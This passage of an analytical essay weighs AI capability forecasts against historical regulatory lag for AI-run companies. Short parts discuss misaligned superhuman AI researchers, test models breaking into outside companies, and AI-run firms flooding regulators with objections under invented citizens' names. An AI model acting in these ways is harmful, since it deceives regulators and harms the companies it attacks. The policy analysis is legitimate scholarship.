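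The pace has changed before. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). At one doubling every seven months, horizons would grow about 70-fold over the same 43 months, from 27 hours to roughly a year of work. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and she thought her guess was much too low. METR's November figure, measured on a harder set of tasks, is close to her January guess.

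Doublings of the time horizon are not equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for these systems than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's standard tasks differ from running a company, because they have answers that a computer can check and most of a manager's work does not. METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, asking models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise warns that the recent speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check.

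*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, an extrapolation from METR's data gave a horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure inside Google (about nine minutes). Critics have suggested that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible, which would make the horizons look shorter than they are. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not a hundredfold difference.

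### Whether a law would still fit

The older capabilities changed slowly by comparison. American railroad track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 166,000 in 1890, doubling about every nine and a half years. More importantly, railroads could do much the same things to farmers in 1887 as in 1850, so the law passed in 1887 still fit the problem.

The AI Act was still a draft when ChatGPT made it out of date. That is better evidence than any extrapolation that AI-run organizations fit poorly with the past cases. An American law on AI-run companies that took as long to pass could easily describe agents that nobody used anymore.

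But some laws depend on the technology more than others. A rule that an AI agent must keep a certain kind of log may be out of date in two years, while a rule that a company must hold enough assets to pay for the harm it does would apply to both Mona and a far more capable successor. The Sherman Act was broad enough to reach holding companies, though it did so slowly. The third premise therefore looks wrong for detailed technical rules and mostly right for broad rules on liability, assets and disclosure.

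### Forecasts of months and of decades

How much a long regulatory lag matters depends on when capable AI managers arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI could presumably run a company.

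On that timetable, nearly every historical lag is too long. If a disaster put AI on the agenda in December 2026 and Congress took the median ten months, the law would pass in October 2027. In most of the group's simpler models, the AI researcher arrives between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. An overseer that arrived after the median lag in the American record, in 2056, would miss the whole transition.

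The group's forecasts have moved a lot in one year:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found measurable progress running at about 65 percent of the pace in their own earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.
- In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028.
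- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made little change. They also conceded that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would amount to automated coding.
- In November they moved to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Three months earlier, an effect that large had less than a 4 percent chance even under the group's most aggressive model. It is sensible to change a forecast after a surprise, but the biggest single influence on this one is a report whose key evidence the public can't read.

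In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from the METR report. He is confident that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but much less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a more capable model changes society only through a long series of steps, each of which can happen only so fast. Developers have to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and then organizations and laws have to adapt. As an early example, Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* report that about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5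 percent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance quickly, so they insist that a new breakthrough should not cast doubt on their view. METR's figures therefore do not refute it. If they are right, a regulatory lag of 20 or 30 years would seem less strange, because the technology would take as long to spread. But the lag would not necessarily be shorter, because slow adoption also delays its starting date.

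The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects do not put AI in the same class as earlier technologies. The objection is fair for any reference class, since two things can spread at the same speed but do different things. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument that AI's effects will be slow is no reason to delay laws against harms it already causes, such as deepfakes.

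The café is weaker evidence for the slow view than its losses suggest. Institutional obstacles such as leases, permits and hiring are supposed to slow adoption, but Mona handled the permits and hiring well. It lost track of how many gloves it had bought, a technical fault that developers have every reason to fix. New AI-run firms also avoid one of the slowest steps in adoption, rebuilding an existing organization. They still need customers, which the San Francisco shop did not find.

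### Absorbing the harm

In every past case, society survived the delay in regulation and could still pass a law afterwards, though some of the harms, above all the deaths on the roads, were terrible.

The past cases are all harms that societies survived, partly because of how the sample came about. A harm that destroyed the society it struck would leave no regulator, and so no founding date to enter in a table of lags. The record can't show that the next harm will be survivable, however many cases it contains.

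Lifland and colleagues think it might not be. They believe that AI companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would leave everyone in a very bad position. They want the industry to pause, or at least slow down considerably.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that harm happens when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there is time to limit what it can do. They write that keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard." They favor resilience, meaning institutions that can take a shock and adapt, over trying to predict or prevent everything.

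The break-ins of summer 2026 count against the first part of that reply, because the models that attacked outside companies were still being tested. The damage was limited, which fits the second part. Neither side has much evidence about large AI-run organizations, since none exist. Society can very likely absorb the cost of ordinary commercial harm, such as fraud or unpaid debts. For the dangers Lifland and colleagues describe, past lags may still predict when a law will arrive, but there is no assurance that a law passed then would be of any use.

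### Organizations that lobby

Firms have long tried to influence their regulators, as the railroads and the car dealers did. An AI-run organization could do the same much more cheaply. Caputo describes how firms already flood an agency with studies and objections to gain grounds to sue if it fails to answer one. An AI agent could write thousands of objections in an afternoon, or submit them under the names of thousands of invented citizens. Caputo also warns that agencies cannot properly oversee firms whose tools they do not understand.

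So far, people have manipulated AI agents more than the agents have manipulated anyone. Journalists, for example, got the vending machine to give away its stock. An AI also cannot vote, donate in its own name or promise an official a job, which have been important sources of corporate influence. But the owners of AI-run firms and the companies that sell the models can do all of these things, and one of the Delaware bill's chief advocates heads an AI company.

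The fifth premise is therefore reasonable now but doubtful later. It would fail first in rulemaking, where written argument matters most, and last in Congress, where members also answer to voters.

### Whether AI could speed up regulators

Agencies can use AI too. American agencies had reported about 3,600 uses by the spring of 2026 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo divides an agency's work into three kinds and expects AI to help with each to a different degree.

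AI should help most with large numbers of routine decisions, such as benefit claims and license applications, where an official matches facts to fixed criteria. For technical rules, it could summarize studies and sort comments, though it can't resolve scientific disputes. It should help least with choices between values, such as how much cost to accept for more safety. Caputo fears that officials would pass off such choices as neutral calculations, and wants AI only to set out who would gain or lose.

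The greatest time savings would therefore come after a statute exists. In the derivatives case, however, 29 of the 31 years passed before Congress acted. The first working power followed about two years later, so an agency that worked twice as fast would have saved only about one year. Even a perfect bill drafted by an AI in 1998 would not have shortened the delay, because the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and Congress did not want a bill.

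AI could shorten the earlier wait only by changing what legislators know. If an agency could search the trading records of thousands of AI-run firms and show a committee who was losing money and why, its members might not need a crash to persuade them. But the agency would first need a legal right to see those records, which usually requires a statute.
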